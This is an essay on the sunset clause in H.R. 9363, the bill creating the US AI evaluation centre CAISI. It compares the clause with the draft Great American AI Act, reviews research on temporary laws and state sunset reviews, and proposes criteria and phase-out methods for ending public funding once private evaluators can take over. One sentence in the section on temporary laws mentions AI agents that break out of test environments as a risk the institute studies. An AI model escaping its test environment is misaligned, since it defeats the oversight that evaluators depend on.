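Jay Obernolte introduced the bill, H.R. 9363, in June 2026. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which replaced the original text, would authorise $20 million for the centre in each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032. The section that creates the centre would end five years after the bill became law.

These two periods don't match. If the president signed the bill in mid-December 2026, the centre's legal authority would end in mid-December 2031, but the authorisation would run until the end of September 2032. Congress would have authorised more than nine months of funding for a section of law that had expired. (An authorisation is only permission to spend, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.)

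The centre's end date doesn't depend on whether private organisations supply the same work. Its annual report would cover its budget, goals, staff shortages, foreign competitors and new AI capabilities, but not whether anyone else could do its work. The director would have to assess whether companies were adopting voluntary standards, but that wouldn't show who would pay for independent testing.

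The bill doesn't guarantee public information either. The director could publish the centre's evaluations but would not have to. Anything a developer or an outside evaluator gave the centre would stay confidential unless that organisation agreed to release it, and no government could use it to regulate the organisation's related activities.

That confidentiality rule is in the section that expires, and the text does not specify what would happen to information the centre already held. Other laws protect trade secrets, but a cautious developer might share less in the fifth year than in the first.

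The U.S. House of Representatives' draft Great American AI Act, from which Obernolte and Lori Trahan later made separate bills, provides more money and has an earlier end date than the committee's text. The table compares the two.

| | H.R. 9363, committee substitute | Draft Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised funding | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 |
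| End of CAISI's section | Five years after enactment | Three years after enactment |
| Fees | None | From large developers and licensed auditors |
| Publication | Evaluations, if the director chooses | Periodic summaries of audit findings, with redactions |
| Company information | Public only if the company consents | Public only if the company consents |
| Test of private provision | None | None |

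The fees could cover all of the centre's costs, and the director could spend them without waiting for Congress. But the power to collect them would also lapse after three years, so the sunset could close the centre even if fees had already replaced taxpayer funding.

Obernolte originally wanted a more durable body. According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, he said in January 2026 that the government needed one with a "long-term mission" and that it was unhealthy for each administration to start a new agency. He may have accepted an end date to win votes, as sponsors often do.

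The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29 to 0. The committee's amendments gave the centre more work, including on standards for AI agents and on AI systems that carry out AI research, but none concerned the sunset. Obernolte proposed and then withdrew amendments to raise the authorisation to $100 million a year and to remove a limit of 15 on the technical experts the centre could hire under special pay rules. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that he called $20 million "insufficient" but expected to have a better idea of the right amount by the time the bill reached the House floor.

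It had not reached that point by 17 September, according to Saxena. In late November, Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer's AI legislation before the new Congress met on 3 January. The version it described included $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, as in the draft, so the centre might get five times the money for a much shorter period.

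### What temporary laws achieve

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) examines statutes that expire on a set date, which make up a significant part of Congress's work. Gersen thought they particularly suited newly recognised risks, because legislators know little when they write the first law and will know more when it expires. AI testing fits this description. When the United States announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023, nobody knew how much of the institute's work would involve AI agents that break out of test environments.

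A sunset also means that a programme's supporters have to assemble a majority to renew it, instead of only having to block attempts to abolish it. That is an advantage if the programme has become useless but still employs people in many congressional districts.

*Lasting legislation* (Kysar, 2011) recommends a presumption against temporary laws. It argues that they tend not to give legislators better information or more flexibility, and that they disrupt people's plans. H.R. 9363 supports Kysar's doubt that temporary laws better inform legislators, because it sets a deadline without requiring anyone to collect the evidence Congress would need.

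Supporters of sunsets also claim that they make budgets more honest, because Congress sees a new cost estimate at every renewal. Viswanathan (2007), in *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code*, found that legislators had instead used them to make costs look smaller. A tax cut that expires after five years seems to cost about half as much over ten years as a permanent one, even if everybody expects Congress to renew it. Because Congress sets CAISI's budget every year, a sunset is less likely to disguise its cost, but it also adds less financial discipline than it would to a tax cut that otherwise continues automatically.

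Even a successful programme may not be renewed. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends on whether key legislators find the permanent policy that would apply after expiry acceptable, not on the temporary policy. CAISI already exists without a law of its own, so if its section expired, the Commerce Department could probably keep running it much as it does now. A legislator who was content with that might let the section lapse however well the centre had performed. An incident database that depended on its own statute could close if that statute lapsed. A drafter should therefore decide what happens after the end date as carefully as the date itself.

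#### Lobbying and lost staff

Viswanathan warns that uncertainty about renewal lets legislators extract favours from lobbyists. A developer could also use the deadline, for example by offering to support CAISI's renewal if Congress kept the rule that company information needs the company's consent.

In 2015, Congress passed a law on sharing information about cyberattacks with a ten-year limit, and it has since extended the law to 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* describes a campaign for a longer renewal, in which 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders asking them to keep the law until 2035. The sunset has also prompted a useful revision, since the House's renewal provision would add a definition of AI and update the sharing procedures.

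That law protects companies from liability when they share information, so they have good reason to campaign for it. The patients and small businesses that might benefit from published AI evaluations are not comparably organised to campaign for them. If renewal depends on lobbying, Congress may keep the programmes that private interests value most, which are also the ones private money could most easily support.

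An end date affects hiring well before it arrives. At a House hearing, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that CAISI should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop. A five-year limit would matter little to someone who joined for two years in 2027, but someone who received the same offer in 2031 might reasonably turn it down. The centre could also lose its best people while Congress was still deciding.

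#### The record of the states

American states have much more experience with sunset reviews, in which an agency closes unless the legislature renews it. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* finds the most consistent gains from laws that apply to agencies, though the gains vary in size and durability between states. It attributes success to a believable threat of closure and a thorough review, and recommends spreading reviews over time and measuring results as well as budgets.

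A study of state sunset reviews, summarised by the Mercatus Center, describes agencies that continued after review, many with changes. It concludes that sunset review is best understood as a way of bargaining. Many state legislators work part-time and know less than the agencies they oversee, so the threat of closure gives them influence over what an agency does.

When renewing CAISI, Congress could use that influence to make the centre publish its results, or to stop it studying a subject that embarrassed a powerful company. The state evidence also comes mostly from bodies such as licensing boards, whose rules impose costs on other people, so closing a useless board saves those costs immediately. Closing a research programme saves its budget, but it may be years before anyone misses the knowledge it would have produced.

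### Problems with a condition

A sunset condition tied to private supply would fit the proposal better than a fixed end date. But it would also give people reasons to change what they pay for, and some of them would benefit from a wrong finding about whether the condition had been met.

#### Private supply that depends on a law

A sunset condition should state whether private supply counts when a law compels it. If developers buy audits only because a law requires them to, the market failure remains, and the audits would stop if Congress repealed the law. Whether such supply should count depends on whether the aim is to save public money or to end the government's role.

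A temporary mandate can sometimes produce a lasting change. *Libertarian Paternalism, Path Dependence, and Temporary Law* (Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams, 2013) discusses a smoking ban in Champaign, Illinois. A bar owner may be afraid to ban smoking first, even if most customers would come to prefer it. A temporary ban lets everybody try smoke-free bars, and bars can allow smoking again afterwards if they dislike the change. However, people may have to change their habits twice, and legislators may write a temporary law carelessly.

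AI audits could work in the same way. If hospitals and banks still required them after the mandate expired, that would be strong evidence of private demand. Congress would need to keep the public programme open until it knew whether they did. Under the draft Great American AI Act, the audit requirement and CAISI's section would expire together, so public testing could end before anyone knew whether private auditors would stay in business.

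#### Paying until the programme closes

Developers could also fund independent work only until the public programme ended. Suppose published evaluations cost the leading developers $50 million a year in lost sales and extra repairs. They give a private evaluator $20 million a year for three years, the government closes its own programme, and the developers then stop paying. By avoiding the $50 million annual cost, they recover the $60 million they spent in little more than a year.

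If public testing resumed one year after the developers withdrew, they would gain only $50 million and the plan would lose money. But if rebuilding the team took another two years, they would gain $150 million. The government could still make the plan unprofitable if, before closing the programme, it required the developers to put five years of the evaluator's budget in a trust. They would then have to pay $160 million for eight years of work, which is more than the $150 million they would gain.

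Such a scheme would be hard to organise, because each developer would rather let the others pay. A sunset condition still needs to protect against a sudden withdrawal of funding, since a fall in AI share prices could cause one without anybody planning it.

#### Free public work and hidden demand

Public funding could also delay the private supply that is supposed to replace it. A hospital that would pay $200,000 for a test of a medical chatbot has no reason to do so if CAISI publishes a similar test for free. A reviewer would then find no private demand and recommend that CAISI continue, even though a market might appear if it stopped.

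The reverse mistake is also possible. Private funders may support the easy work because a public programme maintains the shared test methods and trains the staff. Private supply then looks strong but would weaken as soon as the public programme closed.

A sunset condition can also discourage fundraising. If an evaluator loses a dollar of public money for every dollar it raises privately, it gains nothing by looking for donors. Donors who want the government to keep paying also have a reason not to give. Both problems would shrink if grant-holders could keep most of their public money for a few years after finding private support.

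#### Who decides that the condition is met

A programme's staff would probably want to keep it, developers might want it to close, and a finance ministry would welcome the saving, so none of them should certify the result alone. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office could check the money and the number of published results. A panel of researchers without grants from either the programme or the developers would have to judge quality. Because the field is so small, some of them would have to come from neighbouring subjects or other countries.

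The certifier also needs to know how sure to be. Suppose a programme costs $20 million a year and reviews take place every two years. Keeping it unnecessarily until the next review wastes $40 million. If closing it wrongly does $160 million of damage, closure makes sense only if the probability *p* that private supply will last satisfies

*p* × 40 > (1 − *p*) × 160

so the certifier should be at least 80% sure. For an incident database that cost $5 million a year and whose loss would do the same damage, the figure would be 94%. The cheaper a programme is compared with the harm from interrupting it, the stronger the evidence for closing it should be.

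A law also has to say what happens if nobody finishes the review. The Archbridge Institute favours letting a programme lapse unless legislators act, because otherwise renewal becomes a habit. But if a programme lapses automatically, an administration could end one it finds awkward by delaying the review, and Congress often misses its deadlines for unrelated reasons. A reasonable compromise is a single one-year extension at the existing budget, after which the programme ends unless Congress votes to keep it.

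### An illustrative test

The test below turns "sustainable private provision" into five requirements. The numbers are illustrative, and a legislature would need evidence from the programme's first years before choosing real ones.

| Requirement | Illustrative threshold |
|---|---|
| Volume | Private money pays for work on at least 80% of the questions on a list that reviewers publish beforehand |
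| Quality | Reviewers who don't know who paid rate the private work at least as highly as the public work, and a second team can reproduce nine of ten sampled results |
| Openness | At least 90% of results are free to read within six months, with an independent check on anything withheld for security |
| Concentration of funders | No funder provides more than 25% of the money, and developers together provide no more than 40% |
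| Secured income | Binding promises or an endowment cover the next five years |

Private provision would have to meet all five requirements at two reviews in a row. Averaging the scores would be a mistake, because a developer could make up for secrecy by paying for many confidential tests.

Counting questions is better than counting private spending, which can grow because salaries have risen or because developers have paid for many versions of a test that their models are likely to pass. The reviewers would have to update their list of questions as AI systems changed, and should explain why they removed any question.

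The standard of openness has to be fixed. CAISI could comply with H.R. 9363 without publishing anything, so private work that nobody could read might satisfy a rule requiring it to be "as open as the public programme".

The limit on each funder's share also needs to be paired with a test of what happens if several funders cut their gifts at once. Suppose four foundations each give an evaluator $5 million a year, exactly 25% of its income. If three of them depend on AI shares and a crash makes each cut its gift to $3 million, the evaluator's income falls by 30%, from $20 million to $14 million. Reviewers could therefore estimate the effect of a crash and refuse to pass any funding arrangement under which the evaluator would lose more than a fifth of its income.

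### Applying the test to different kinds of work

#### Model evaluations

Private evaluations of ordinary commercial risks could probably meet the volume requirement first, especially if the law required audits. They would be less likely to meet the openness requirement, because customers and developers usually want confidential reports. A private evaluator that earned 20% of its income from each of five developers would be within the 25% limit but would exceed the limit on developers' combined share. Contracts renewed every six months would not secure five years of income either.

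Congress could stop paying for tests that banks and hospitals are willing to buy, but keep paying for published comparisons between models. The sunset condition should not apply to evaluations that require secret knowledge of weapons, because publishing them would be dangerous.

#### Basic research

Basic research would meet the openness requirement more easily, because academics want to publish. The main obstacle would be dependence on a few donors, since Coefficient Giving alone could exceed the 25% limit.

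Five years of secured income might also be too short to attract people who would first need a doctorate. Eight or ten years would be more sensible, and an endowment would be better still. At a 4% spending rate, a $500 million endowment would provide $20 million a year. That would meet the income requirement permanently if the investments did reasonably well, without anyone having to profit from the research.

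An endowment from one developer would still be a problem if the developer controlled which questions were studied. But if the developer gave the money irrevocably to an independent institution, the limit on a single funder would matter less, because the donor could no longer threaten to withdraw its funding. Reviewers could exempt such gifts from the limit after checking who appoints the institution's board.

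#### Incident records

For incident records, the volume requirement should measure how many incidents the private database misses. Reviewers could collect incidents from court cases, insurers and the press, and check how many the database had recorded. A database that contained 60 out of 100 would fail an 80% threshold, even if it had thousands of other entries.

A private operator could not make developers report incidents, but the public alternatives now before Congress have limited powers too. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a voluntary reporting programme and a national database. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a proposed board that would investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent repeats. The board could not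 regulate, and its findings would not expose anyone to legal liability, which might make companies more willing to cooperate.

Legislators seem to be moving towards making the existing catalogue of software flaws permanent. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*, reported a plan to put the federal cybersecurity agency's role in the catalogue into law after the catalogue's contract nearly lapsed in 2025. The same approach makes sense for a database of AI incidents. A legislature could reasonably set no sunset for the database and still invite rival bids to run it every five years.

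### Ways of ending the money

Even a well-designed test can give the wrong answer, so the method of withdrawal should limit the damage.

| Method | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Single end date | Everyone can plan for it | All the money stops at once, whether or not a replacement exists |
| Taper | Private payers can take over gradually | The team may become too small to do the work |
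| Trial withdrawal | Reveals demand that free public work conceals | Payers may behave differently during a trial |
| Automatic restart | Corrects a mistaken closure | Trained staff may already have left |

A **taper** could cut a $20 million budget by $5 million a year until it reached zero in the fourth year. Each cut could depend on whether private income had replaced enough of the previous one. For example, the second cut would go ahead if private income rose by at least $4 million after the first, but if it rose by only $2 million, the budget would stay at $15 million until the next review. The Manufacturing Extension Partnership also had a taper, but its schedule had no such condition.

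Gradually reducing funding works badly for a task that has a minimum size. If a team needs 12 people to evaluate a model, half the budget may buy no complete evaluations. Ending support for whole subjects one at a time would be better.

**Trial withdrawal** means stopping public money for part of a programme to see whether anyone else will pay. An agency that funds model evaluation on 12 subjects could choose four at random and stop funding them for two years. If private payers took over three of the four, and private work on the other eight stayed the same, the programme had probably been paying for work that private payers would have funded.

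The trial could still mismeasure demand. If customers expected free tests to return after two years, some would wait, and the trial would understate demand. Developers who wanted the programme to close might pay generously during the trial, which would overstate demand. The agency could reduce both problems by not promising a date for free tests to return and by requiring private payers to commit money beyond the end of the trial.

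This method suits frequent evaluations with identifiable customers. It would work poorly for testing support for an incident database, because nobody could later recover every missing report. Two years would also be too short to learn much about basic research, though it would show which researchers had found new jobs.

An **automatic restart** would release public money if private provision fell below the threshold after the program closed. Congress could put a year's budget in reserve and let the Government Accountability Office release it. Someone would have to keep measuring private provision, so a small public cost would remain even if the restart were never needed. A later Congress could cancel the reserve, but it would have to do so openly.

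If public funding can restart, developers have less reason to withdraw strategically, but honest donors may be less careful about leaving because they know the government will step in. The government could shorten the gap before a restart by keeping a few employees, test methods and access agreements, which would cost perhaps a tenth of the full budget.

H.R. 9363 could include most of this with only modest changes. With reviews in the second and fourth years, private provision could pass twice before the five-year limit, leaving about a year's notice before the centre closed. If it failed either review, the centre would continue and the reviewers would repeat the review two years later. Congress would also have to require publication from the start, because reviewers can't compare private evaluations with publicly funded ones that the director hasn't released.
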